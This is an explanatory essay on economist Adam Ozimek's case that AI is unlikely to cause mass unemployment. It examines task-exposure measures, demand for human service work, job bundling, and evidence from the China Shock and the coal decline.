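# Adam Ozimek's case against predictions of mass unemployment from AI

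## Who is Adam Ozimek, and what does he claim about AI and jobs?

Adam Ozimek is a US economist who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause mass unemployment, meaning high and lasting joblessness across the economy. He is chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, and writes for its Substack newsletter, Agglomerations. He also posts on X as @ModeledBehavior. He set out his position most fully in two newsletter articles, from February and June 2026, and discussed each in a podcast interview the day the article came out.

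The podcast is The New Bazaar, which EIG sponsors. Its host, Cardiff Garcia, is EIG's editorial director and introduces Ozimek as an old pal in *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), so the interviews are friendly. But Garcia does raise objections, and Ozimek makes some of his plainest concessions in answering them.

Beyond his work on AI, Ozimek has proposed a wage subsidy with Ben Glasner, another EIG economist. Under a wage subsidy, the government tops up what a worker earns from an employer. According to the February interview, Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), Ozimek is also part-owner of a restaurant and bar with an arcade and a bowling alley, which may be why he uses waiters and bartenders as examples so often.

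### Tasks, jobs and unemployment

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A waiter greets customers, answers questions about the menu, carries food and brings the check. A tablet on the table can handle the check and leave the waiter employed, with more time for the other tasks. Researchers use "task exposure" to mean the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. If AI could do or greatly speed up seven of an occupation's ten tasks, its exposure is roughly 70%. That figure is not a forecast of job loss. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, similarly says that AI may take over many of the tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

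Ozimek says this happened to him. He used to think he was good at finding connections between bodies of research. Then Glasner advised him to tell the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT, in writing, exactly what kind of researcher he wanted them to be, and they began to search the literature much as he would have. He told The New Bazaar that he first thought he had lost one of his tasks, but then thought that the task had never been essential and that he still had a great deal of work to do.

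The example illustrates the mechanism fairly, but it is a favorable case because Ozimek is a senior economist who chooses his own questions. In February he said that he already handed much of his data work to research assistants, whom he jokingly called his smart machines. Junior jobs, the subject of the best-known warning about AI, may consist largely of the tasks that senior people hand off.

Displacement means losing a job because a machine or a competitor now does the work. It doesn't necessarily raise unemployment, because displaced workers can find other jobs. In *AI versus the China Shock*, the Economic Innovation Group's June article, Ozimek and two co-authors point out that layoffs and business closures end roughly 30 million US jobs a year, even outside recessions. The national unemployment rate stays low because workers move from shrinking firms and sectors to growing ones.

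A textbook formula states this relation exactly. Suppose that each month a share *s* of employed people become unemployed and a share *f* of unemployed people find work. If nobody enters or leaves the labor force, the unemployment rate settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*). For example, if 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 25% of the unemployed find work, the rate settles at about 3.8%. Doubling the share who lose their jobs to 2% raises the rate to about 7.4%. Halving the share who find work to 12.5% has the same effect, even if job losses don't increase.

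The official unemployment rate counts jobless people only if they are looking for work, which matters for judging claims about AI and jobs. In some US manufacturing towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports, people without work stopped looking and so dropped out of the unemployment figures.

### The predictions of mass unemployment

The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and he told the news site Axios the same month that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of payroll records, cites the jobs forecast as part of its background. By the formula, if a quarter of the unemployed still found work each month, a steady 20% unemployment rate would require more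 than 6% of all workers to lose their jobs every month. If only a tenth found work each month, losses of 2.5% would be enough.

Amodei also argues that AI differs from earlier machines, for reasons summarized in *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his view, many earlier technologies improved over decades, affected workers in particular sectors and left people clear roles alongside the machines. AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, so displaced workers may find few openings in their own field or ways into another. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses.

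Tawil collects other warnings too. The economist Anton Korinek has written that labor could become "optional for the economy" if the attempt to build artificial general intelligence succeeds. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, called mass unemployment from AI a potential crisis. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimated in a report that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs over ten years.

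Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, gave the shortest timeline. According to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, he predicted in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks within twelve to eighteen months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Newport adds that some AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have since begun to retreat from such predictions.

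These forecasts are about different things. Suleyman's, as Newport quotes it, is about tasks. Korinek's depends on a technical success that may not happen. Half of all entry-level office jobs could disappear without mass unemployment if the people who would have held them found other work at a normal pace. Amodei's range of 10% to 20% and Raimondo's warning are about unemployment itself and conflict most directly with Ozimek's view.

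Ozimek disagrees with much of the public about AI and jobs, but not with most other economists. In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, Klein cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. The economists Klein had consulted were mostly skeptical of mass joblessness.

But their reasons for doubt differ. Tawil describes a "patient" camp, which expects technical limits and slow adoption to spread the effects over decades, and an "excited" camp, which expects AI to create more work than it eliminates. Ozimek makes both kinds of argument. He expects richer consumers to want more services from other people, and he expects shortages of computing hardware to slow AI's spread.

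In February, Ozimek argued against a general mood in which AI is either a useless bubble about to burst or a force that will replace everyone. He remarks that the same person sometimes holds both views. In June, he and his co-authors criticized an analogy between AI and the job losses that followed the rise of Chinese imports, which they attribute to "a number of economists, journalists, and other experts". These are his two main articles, and neither is a reply to Amodei or any other named forecaster.

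### His statements in order

Ozimek made few traceable comments about AI and employment before 2026, on X or elsewhere, and none of them sets out his view in detail. The position people now associate with him took shape over about four months.

On February 9, 2026, he published the Economic Innovation Group article *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. His central observation is that many jobs have survived even though machines can do them, because customers value having a person do the work, a preference he calls the human touch. He sees "glimmers of hope" in this, but writes that nothing in the article is evidence against rapid and disruptive change. In plenty of jobs the human touch doesn't matter to customers, and even where it does, they may still choose a machine that is cheaper or better.

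Ozimek even calls it "absolutely possible" that competition with AI will push many workers' marginal product below their reservation wage. This means that what an extra worker adds to a firm's output would be worth less than the lowest pay the worker would accept, so no employer could profitably hire them. He thinks this is most likely if change comes so fast that people leave one automated career for another that AI then automates too. But he calls the threat to work "overrated", because he expects substantial demand for human labor to remain even then, and government can build on it.

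In the interview that day, he summed up his position by saying it is difficult to rule out a world in which automation disrupts the labor market: "It's not my base case, but I think it is possible." A base case is the scenario a forecaster treats as most likely, so the phrase implies that he thinks severe disruption is less likely than something milder. But it could describe a chance of 5% or 40%.

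He was firmer about how far disruption could go. He described one world in which machines do everything better than people and another in which they do everything better except where the human touch has value, and he thought the second more likely. He also called proposals for a six-month pause in AI research "a fool's errand". When Garcia called him optimistic, he said "I guess", then objected that a true optimist would not be planning for income redistribution and wage subsidies.

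His next piece on the subject, "AI and Young-adult Jobs: The Real Mystery", appeared in the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) newsletter on March 5. He wrote it with Nathan Goldschlag, EIG's research director. Its subtitle, "Start by using the right measures", suggests a dispute over employment data.

Ozimek's second main article, written with Goldschlag and Jason Harrison, followed on June 18. They compare a possible wave of white-collar job losses, which they call the AI Shock, to the China Shock, the lasting job losses that some US industries and towns suffered as Chinese imports rose from the 1990s. They describe the AI Shock as "merely a potential shock" for now, and argue that the workers most exposed to AI resemble those who came through the China Shock well. They consider an AI Shock as bad as the China Shock "not impossible" but "unlikely". They also consider a worst case unlikely,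 in which AI displaces workers faster and in larger numbers than even pessimists forecast. They recommend "a large dose of humility", and accept that an overnight upheaval of the labor market would make comparisons with any past shock pointless.

Those sentences have three authors, but Ozimek hedged similarly when he spoke for himself in an interview that day. Asked about a future in which AI and robots together threaten nearly the whole workforce, he called it a science-fiction outcome but added, "You never want to say never about these sorts of things." He also volunteered that he had been among those who misjudged trade with China. He was in graduate school at the time and did not expect it to leave so many low-skilled workers in particular places without jobs. In June he argued that experts who made that mistake are now overcorrecting by expecting similar damage from every shock. He may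 be right, but his own record on the China Shock is no reason to trust his instinct about the next one, so his argument has to rest on the evidence about workers and places.

### Two questions

In the June interview, Ozimek separates two questions that much of the debate treats as one: how likely AI is to cause a wave of job losses, and how well the displaced workers would recover if it did. The first question concerns *s* in the formula above and the second concerns *f*, though Ozimek does not use the formula himself. Mass unemployment requires heavy job losses, a slow return to work, or some of each, and these conditions must last.

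Ozimek gives reasons to doubt that a shock is likely, but he doesn't estimate its probability. He notes that workers whose tasks AI takes over may have other tasks to do. If AI makes an industry more productive and its prices fall, customers may also buy enough extra to keep its workers busy. But he concedes in the June article that there is no evidence on how large a share of a job's tasks AI must do before the job is at serious risk. Until someone measures that, both his view that a severe shock is not the most likely outcome and the opposite view remain judgments.

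He is more confident about how workers would recover, describing himself as "more optimistic than a lot of commentators". He has data to support this, since economists have followed workers through earlier waves of job loss and found that the better educated and better paid generally did best. But this evidence is about what happens after a shock and doesn't make the shock less likely, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs to come true.

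The two questions are also not fully independent. After a large wave of layoffs, more people compete for the same vacancies. They also spend less, so other workers lose their jobs too, and everyone takes longer to find work. Ozimek accepts that this happened in the towns that Chinese imports hit hardest. He expects AI's effects to be more spread out, and therefore easier to absorb.

Ozimek gives no date, probability or unemployment rate for his claim in either article, while the period covered by Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs ends in May 2030. A rise in US unemployment from 4.3% in March 2026 to, say, 7% would weaken Ozimek's claim without clearly refuting it, because he has never said how high unemployment would have to go, or for how long, to count as the mass unemployment he thinks unlikely.

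## Why would a job survive once a machine can do its tasks?

Ozimek's case starts with jobs that people still do even though machines have long been able to do them. His February article for the Economic Innovation Group opens with the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895. It read music from holes in a paper roll and used air pressure to press the keys, so the person pumping the pedals didn't need to know how to play. Hotels, bars and restaurants still hire pianists 130 years later, and player pianos are now rare.

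Recordings were tougher competition for musicians. Anyone can now listen to the greatest recorded performances for almost nothing, yet bars across the United States still pay live bands, including some that Ozimek describes as terrible. More than 200,000 people in the country work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

People can prefer a person for reasons other than quality. In 2008 a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million turned out to be a forgery, and the owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual copy. Garcia pointed out in the February Economic Innovation Group interview that chess programs easily beat the best human players, but people still want to watch humans play each other.

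Musicians who accompanied silent films in cinemas did lose their jobs to a machine, after recorded sound arrived with *The Jazz Singer* in 1927. A union created the Music Defense League, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on a failed campaign against "canned music". Ozimek himself says that this job is "long gone", but he offers no rule for telling which jobs will go the same way. Hotels still employ pianists even though guests don't come for them, so the loss of the cinema jobs is hard to explain just by audiences coming for the film and caring little about the accompaniment.

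Ozimek's main example outside the arts is the waiter. Ziosk's tabletop tablets, which let diners order and pay without speaking to anyone, reached 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013 and are now in thousands of restaurants. There are still 1.9 million waiters, slightly below the peak, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1% over the next decade. Ozimek adds that expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets.

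Ozimek goes too far when he writes that on paper the waiter's job has been "fully automated" for over a decade. A tablet takes orders and payments, but it doesn't carry plates or clear tables. Waiters may have survived partly because nobody has built a cheap machine for the physical work, regardless of what diners prefer. Self-checkout, another of his examples, leaves the scanning to the customer. Music is the clearest example, because a recording replaces everything the audience hears.

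### Comparing the jobs with their peaks

In a comment under the February article, a reader objected that the number of musicians per head in the US has fallen by about half since 1900, because the population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times. The population figure is about right, since the country had some 76 million people in 1900 and has about 340 million now. The reader estimated the musician figure from Ozimek's chart. Together, the two figures imply a fall of about 45%, slightly less than the reader claimed.

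Recent counts of musicians have also fallen. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* profile lists 187,600 jobs in 2018, and the current edition lists 169,800 in 2024. These figures leave out composers and count jobs instead of people, so they don't contradict Ozimek's total.

Travel agents have done much worse. Their employment is more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years, according to figures from the economist Ernie Tedeschi that fellow economist Luis Garicano cites in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Ozimek notes that 67,500 agents remain despite online booking. The latest figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* profile, is 61,500 jobs in 2025, with almost no change expected by 2035. The human touch preserved some of the jobs, as the surviving agents moved upmarket and began to charge planning fees. Average weekly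 earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

Cashiers fall in between. They held about 3.65 million jobs in 2018, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of occupations that writers on automation often call vulnerable. By 2025 the number had fallen 15% to 3.11 million, and the bureau forecasts a further 6% fall by 2035 in its *Cashiers* profile. Ozimek also names sales as a field where the human touch matters, yet the number of telemarketers, who sell by talking to people, halved between 2008 and 2018.

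Ozimek picked most of his examples because the jobs survived, so they can't show how often jobs survive. The bureau's study is better for that because it also tracks 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018. Only about 15% of them, which held 9% of the jobs in 1999, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Travel agent jobs have fallen by roughly 30% a decade since 2000, which is unusually steep. This record supports Ozimek against predictions of sudden collapse, though it ends before ChatGPT and covers technologies that spread more slowly.

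### Does demand for people rise with income?

If AI displaced millions of workers, demand for work with a human touch would have to grow to create jobs for them, as well as keep today's waiters and musicians employed. Ozimek expects it to grow because he thinks the human touch is a normal good, meaning people buy more of it as their incomes rise. He calls this a conjecture, writes that "empirical evidence is hard to come by", and told Garcia that the human touch is hard to quantify.

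His evidence is mostly everyday observation. People with higher incomes spend more on concerts and events, expensive watches and suits come with attentive sales staff, and Americans eat out more than ever. But people who eat out are also paying for food and for not having to cook. In the bureau's study, the number of fast-food and counter workers rose 30% between 2008 and 2018, to 4.2 million, more than twice the number of waiters. Much of the growth in eating out has evidently been at places that offer little personal service.

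Some experimental evidence suggests that the preference exists. Garicano reports that people will pay a premium to own something others can't have, and that the economists Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel found this premium falls by half when a machine made the item. That result supports Ozimek's account of paintings and craft goods, but it doesn't show how the preference changes with income.

A good is normal even if demand for it grows only slightly as people get richer, so the size of the effect matters. Economists measure it by the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when income rises 1%. Suppose incomes rise 30%, relative prices stay the same and each worker serves as many customers as before. Employment in human-touch jobs would then grow 14% with an elasticity of 0.5 and 48% with an elasticity of 1.5. For the 9.5 million or so musicians, waiters, cashiers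 and retail sales workers Ozimek discusses, that would mean 1.3 million or 4.6 million more jobs. In June he discussed how much computing power it would take to replace 5, 10 or 15 million workers. Even the larger gain in these four occupations would not offset the smallest of those losses, though care and teaching could add many more jobs.

Prices would probably change too. If AI makes goods cheaper and waiters' pay keeps up with other pay, restaurant meals become more expensive relative to everything else, and people buy fewer of them than the calculation assumes. If displaced workers compete for these jobs and push pay down, meals get cheaper and employment grows more, at lower wages. The extra income must also reach people who will spend it on services. Ozimek predicts that demand for the human touch will surge if government redistributes some of the gains from AI.

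### What the exposure figures measure

Few customers care whether a person or a program reconciled a company's accounts, so Ozimek needs other arguments for most office work. Those arguments start from an estimate of how many tasks AI could affect. He takes this estimate, in his June article for the Economic Innovation Group, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023).

They used a database that breaks 1,016 US occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for each task, with no loss of quality. Some tasks passed this test with the model alone. Others would pass only if someone built additional software around the model, and the main measure of exposure gives those tasks half weight. For example, an occupation might have ten equally important tasks,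 of which two pass with the model alone and four more would pass with additional software. Its exposure would be 40% on the main measure, 20% if only the first two tasks count, and 60% if all six count fully.

The share of US workers with at least half their tasks exposed varies widely with the choice of weighting, from about 3% on the narrowest version to 19% on the main version and up to 49% on the broadest. Ozimek and his co-authors put it at 27%. At their strictest cutoff, 90% of tasks exposed, the share is less than 1%.

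They also describe exposed tasks as those that can be "done by AI", which overstates what the raters judged. If AI cuts a lawyer's review of a contract from four hours to two, the task counts as exposed, but the lawyer is still reviewing the contract. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. But they also found that the cutoff corresponded closely to whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it, which gives Ozimek's wording some support. The wording also makes the potential shock look larger, so it doesn't favor his conclusion.

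More importantly, the ratings date from 2023 and assume models like those then behind ChatGPT. Ozimek told The New Bazaar that he likes the measure because it covers what AI could do, not only what it does now. The raters did allow for software that people might build around a model, but they treated the model itself as fixed. AI has become far more capable since, so raters today would very likely count more tasks as exposed, and the 27% is probably too low.

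In the same interview, Ozimek inferred from these figures that more than half of the labor market has no exposure, and gave cutting hair as an example. The figures don't support this. A worker outside the 27% may still have 40% of tasks exposed, and Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. They also note that barbers rank oddly high because the method ignores how important each task is to the job, so a barber's bookkeeping can count as much as cutting hair.

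### When cheaper output creates more work

Ozimek takes from James Bessen the idea that lower prices may bring enough extra sales to keep an industry's workers busy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) writes the number of workers an industry needs, *L*, as the quantity customers buy, *D*, divided by output per worker, *A*. In a competitive market where labor is the only cost, the price equals the wage divided by *A*, so doubling output per worker halves the price.

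The effect on jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%. If *e* stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Each worker now produces twice as much, so employment changes by a factor of 2^(*e* − 1):

- With *e* = 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level and employment grows 41%.
- With *e* = 1, sales double and employment stays the same.
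- With *e* = 0.5, sales rise only 41% and employment falls 29%.

Some industries gained jobs as they automated, then lost them as automation continued. In the 19th century, output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. Employment later fell, and the number of workers making broadwoven cloth dropped from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in industries like this one to technology and changing demand. When cloth was expensive, most people had too few clothes, so they bought much more as prices fell. Once they had enough clothes and curtains, further price cuts increased sales only a little.

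Bessen's argument therefore applies only to jobs where customers still want much more of the product. People might find thousands of new uses for cheaper software, but a company needs only one audit a year however cheap audits become. Ozimek and his co-authors say in a footnote that demand must be "sufficiently elastic", but they don't estimate the elasticity for any occupation exposed to AI.

The condition is stricter when labor is only part of the cost. Suppose wages make up half the price of a service and other costs stay the same. Doubling output per worker then lowers the price by a quarter. With *e* = 1.5, sales rise 54% and the industry needs 23% fewer workers, whereas the simple formula gave a 41% rise in employment. Employment would hold steady only if *e* were about 2.4.

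Bessen also leaves out cases in which machines replace labor completely, which he considers rare. If AI could produce a service from start to finish, computers would meet any extra demand without creating work for people in that industry. Speed is another difficulty, since cotton textiles had many decades of growth before employment fell. If AI raised productivity as much within a few years, an industry could satisfy its customers' demand before its workers had time to retrain. In a companion article, *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may force workers into disruptive moves to new industries and occupations.

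### Jobs that are hard to take apart

Exposure may also overstate the danger because an employer can't always hand some of a job's tasks to AI and cut the rest. Garcia raised this argument in the June interview by reading from Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, in which Garicano writes about "messy jobs". A management consultant who only makes slides is exposed to AI, but one who also builds client relationships and deals with office politics is harder to replace, even if AI makes all the slides. Ozimek agreed and advised workers to build a "messier, broader bundle" of skills.

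*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this idea with a job made up of two tasks, one of which AI can either do alone or help a worker do. If the tasks are easy to separate, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over that task and leaves the person a narrower job. If they are hard to separate, the bundle is strong, and the worker keeps the whole job and uses AI to do it better.

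In Silicon Continent, Garicano gives three conditions that make a bundle strong:

- Customers' needs are unpredictable. A routine service call may turn into a delicate complaint, and a manager at a Chinese customer service firm told Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu that constant switching between AI and staff would cost too much.
- Doing one task helps with another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
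- It is hard to tell who caused a mistake. Banks and regulators want a person who is responsible for the result.

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that computers would automate accountants and auditors at 94%. About 1.6 million people do that work now, and official forecasters expect their number to grow 5% in the decade to 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls 6%. Clerks mostly record and reconcile transactions, which software can do as separate tasks, whereas accountants apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits for which they are legally liable.

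A strong bundle keeps a person in the job, but it doesn't determine how many people employers need. If AI lets each accountant serve twice as many clients and the number of clients grows only 40%, firms need 30% fewer accountants, even though no accountant's job has been split up. So the argument about bundles still depends on Bessen's argument about demand.

Bundles can also change. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), AI can change how hard it is to coordinate tasks and pass information between them, which can lead firms to regroup tasks into different jobs even when AI fully automates none of them. A job that is hard to divide today may become easy to divide once AI handles the handoffs better. Liability is a firmer barrier, because removing it would take changes in law as well as better software. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle gain the legal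 and professional standing that managers have, though no institutions for this exist yet.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found evidence for both mechanisms inside firms. Demand for an occupation fell as the average exposure of its tasks to AI rose, but it fell less when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift their effort to the others. Firms that adopted AI also became more productive and hired more, so the overall effect on employment was modest. But workers in the small group with 90% of their tasks exposed have little other work to shift to.

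Junior office workers, who do much of the work that senior staff hand off, are in a weaker position than accountants or consultants with their own clients. According to an outline of Garicano's argument from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, jobs made up of clean, easily checked tasks are at the greatest risk unless strong demand, regulation or a preference for humans protects them. Garicano rejects Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs because he thinks it confuses tasks with jobs, but he also calls the disruption of junior career ladders "real".

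## Would workers displaced by AI find new jobs?

Ozimek expects most white-collar workers who lose a job to AI to find another. His main evidence is the China Shock, even though many of the workers it displaced never recovered. He argues that the damage fell on particular kinds of workers and places, and that AI threatens different ones.

### What happened in the China Shock

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 2% in 1990 to 5% in 2000 and 12% in 2007, with the fastest growth after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. US manufacturing jobs fell from 18.3 million in 1991 to 13.9 million in 2007, according to *Trade Adjustment*, by Autor, Dorn and colleagues. Trade with China was only one cause of the decline. The June Economic Innovation Group article puts the jobs lost to Chinese imports at 1 to 2 million, some at firms outside manufacturing.

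Economists had predicted from their models that trade would lower the relative pay of low-wage workers across the whole country, because people who lost factory jobs would move to other industries or towns and spread the effect thinly. Instead, the losses stayed in manufacturing towns, mostly in the Midwest and South, where some people stopped working altogether or went onto disability benefits. Ozimek, who made the same mistake, recalled on The New Bazaar that Paul Krugman had expected the trade to increase inequality.

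According to *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), economists already knew from earlier research that less educated workers rarely left a place after a downturn, and that people who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less.

The same study, which follows workers and places from 2000 to 2019, finds that employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, but that former factory workers contributed little to the recovery. Moves into other local industries account for less than 15% of the fall in manufacturing employment. The new jobs went mainly to young adults who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first US job. Most of these newcomers went into sectors that paid less than the lost factory work, according to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025). The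 original workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully regained their earnings. So even if employment recovered after an AI Shock, that would not prove that the displaced workers had recovered.

### Comparing the two groups of workers

Ozimek, Harrison and Goldschlag start with a measure that Autor and others developed, the rise in Chinese imports as a share of each industry's output. They calculate it for 1991 to 2007 and use it as the exposure of each worker in that industry. About 82% of US workers had no exposure, including everyone outside manufacturing. Another 14% were in industries where the rise was below 15 percentage points.

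The remaining 5%, about 6 million people, were in industries where the rise was 15 points or more. It was 15 points in tires, 54 in computers and 77 in footwear. These people, roughly a third of manufacturing workers, are the article's China Shock group. Many kept their jobs, and others lost them but recovered quickly.

To measure exposure to AI, the article uses the Eloundou task ratings and repeats the comparison at several cutoffs. The broadest group is workers with at least half their tasks exposed.

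| | China Shock group | Broadest AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the workforce | 5% | 27% |
| High school education or less | about 60% | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | about a third | 43% |

The contrast is sharper at the strictest cutoff, where nearly two-thirds of workers are in the top third of earners. Americans have become better educated since the early 1990s, but this explains only part of the education gap. Compared with other workers of their time, the China Shock group was 10.4 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school, while the AI groups are 13.7 to 24.1 points less likely.

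AI-exposed workers differ less from China Shock workers in pay than in education. China Shock workers were spread almost evenly across the pay scale, and more than half of the broadest AI group is below the top third of that scale. Because the AI group is much larger, its members below the top third make up about 15% of the workforce, three times the share of the whole China Shock group. Its members with a high school education or less make up 4.6% of the workforce, compared with about 3% in the China Shock. The typical AI-exposed worker is therefore better placed than the typical China Shock worker, but the number of vulnerable people could still be larger.

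However, the 5% most exposed to Chinese imports were in serious danger of losing their jobs, while the danger to the 27% is still unknown. The comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI will repeat the China Shock's pattern of harm, but it can't show how many jobs AI will eliminate.

### Who recovered from earlier shocks

The most important evidence for Ozimek's view comes from *Trade Adjustment*, which used Social Security records to follow about half a million workers from 1992 to 2007. All had worked steadily before the shock. Autor and colleagues compared a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of industry exposure with a similar worker at the 25th. They also divided workers into thirds by their earlier pay relative to others of the same age.

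In the lowest-paid third, the more exposed worker lost about 1.2 years' worth of initial earnings over the 16 years. The loss was about two-thirds of a year in the middle third and close to zero in the top third. The June article reports these results correctly, though "much less" somewhat overstates the difference for the middle third, where the loss was still more than half as large as in the bottom third. The estimate for the top third is imprecise, and its margin of error includes both losses and gains of more than a quarter of a year's pay.

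Ozimek told Garcia that the "most skilled, most educated workers seemed to adapt just fine". But these records contain no information on education, so the study can show only that better-paid workers did well. *Places versus People* provides some of the missing evidence, finding that poor outcomes were more common among workers without a college degree.

Ozimek also said that skilled workers recovered partly by moving to other labor markets. The evidence for this is weaker. High-wage workers shifted some of their employment to other regions, but the change was not statistically significant. They recovered mainly by changing employers and industries.

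The June article adds evidence from the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. More educated workers were less likely to lose their jobs, and those who did were less likely to end up in part-time or lower-paid work. The economist Danny Yagan found that workers with the highest initial earnings were the least likely to be jobless in 2015. In census data going back to 1940, unemployment has always been higher among the least educated third of workers than among the most educated third, and usually at least twice as high.

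In the interview, Ozimek also cited coal mining as a case where the best-paid and best-educated workers recovered faster, but coal is a poor example of high pay protecting workers. US coal employment fell by more than half between 2011 and 2021. *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025) followed about 29,500 people who had worked full-time in the industry before the collapse. In 2011 these workers earned $92,000 on average, compared with $77,000 for full-time workers in the comparison group. Only 7% had a college degree, compared with 38% of the comparison group.

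Between 2012 and 2019, the coal workers lost the equivalent of 1.6 years of their earlier earnings relative to similar workers with weaker ties to coal. Those who left for other industries earned 30% less a year than the comparison workers. Colmer and colleagues attribute the losses to the low value of mining skills elsewhere and a shortage of other local jobs. High pay evidently protects workers only if other employers will pay for the same skills. Many office workers have more portable skills than coal miners, but AI could lower the value of those skills at many employers at once.

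### How concentrated the losses would be

The June article also compares exposure across commuting zones, which are groups of counties that each form one local labor market. Exposure to Chinese imports was 5.8 times the average in the ten most exposed zones, 3.2 times in the next 40, and 2.1 times in the 50 after that. Exposure to AI is only 1.2 times the average in the ten zones most exposed to it.

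Job losses do more damage when they are concentrated in one place, because the fall in spending hits the same few local businesses and the central bank can't lower interest rates for one town alone. Ozimek and his co-authors argue that if the China Shock's job losses had been spread evenly across the country, they would have been a small part of normal job turnover.

This holds only if the total is small. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 5% of workers in the average zone were highly exposed to Chinese imports and that 27% are highly exposed to AI. The most exposed zones would then be at 29% for Chinese imports (5.8 times the average) and 32% for AI (1.2 times). An average place would be almost as exposed to AI as the worst-hit places were to Chinese imports. With exposure spread so evenly, displaced workers would have few unaffected places to move to.

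Ozimek also expects the places most exposed to AI to cope better, because they have more graduates. In the interview he pointed to Raleigh, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, which were among the areas most exposed to Chinese imports but did "just fine". But *Places versus People* leaves San Jose out of its analysis because the city's growth in well-paid jobs outside manufacturing was so unusual.

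Broader studies support the general point. Bloom, Handley and colleagues found in *The China Shock Revisited* (2024) that between 1997 and 2007 highly educated areas gained more service jobs from the China Shock than they lost in manufacturing. In less educated areas that depended heavily on manufacturing, the gains barely covered the losses. The size of the gains is disputed, because earlier studies that measured exposure differently found no such offset.

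Coal country shows a similar pattern. Krause (2025), in *Selective Migration and Regional Decline*, studied Appalachian counties between 2007 and 2017 and estimated which of them had lost the most graduates because of economic changes in the 1980s. In the quarter of counties with the largest predicted losses, the later coal collapse did two to four times as much damage to employment, population and earnings. Like the study by Bloom and colleagues, this one is about places, so it suggests that having more graduates helps a local economy adjust, but doesn't show that each graduate who loses a job will recover.

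Big cities may also be more vulnerable than the 1.2 figure implies. A commuting zone can contain both a downtown full of law firms and banks and suburbs where most people work in schools, hospitals and shops, and a zone-wide average hides the difference. If employers emptied their offices, nearby cafés would lose customers and the city would lose property tax revenue. Garcia noted that many exposed workers can work from home, which would spread the losses more widely. Cities have more alternative employers than factory towns did, so they seem unlikely to decline as those towns did, but an office district could still suffer badly.

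### Would the fallback jobs still exist?

Better-paid workers recovered from the China Shock even though it hurt them at first too. Relative to their initial pay, more exposed workers in all three pay groups lost similar amounts of earnings at their original employers. The top third made up about a quarter of that loss at other manufacturers and most of the rest outside manufacturing, where Chinese imports did not compete directly. Low-paid workers mostly moved to other factories, where Chinese competition hurt them again.

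AI could put office workers in the position of those low-paid factory workers. An insurance analyst whose employer replaces analysts with AI might look for work at a bank, a consultancy or a government agency and find that these employers are using the same software. Bloom and colleagues found that about 40% of the China Shock's effect on manufacturing jobs came from workplaces that switched their main activity to services such as research, management and wholesale trade. This happened almost entirely in highly educated areas. Much of that service work is done at a computer, so it is less likely to absorb workers displaced by AI than it was to absorb workers from manufacturing.

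*Places versus People* found that in areas exposed to Chinese imports, nearly all the lost manufacturing jobs had been held by people without a college degree, and the number of graduates working in manufacturing barely fell. The China Shock was therefore a weak test of how graduates cope when demand for their work falls.

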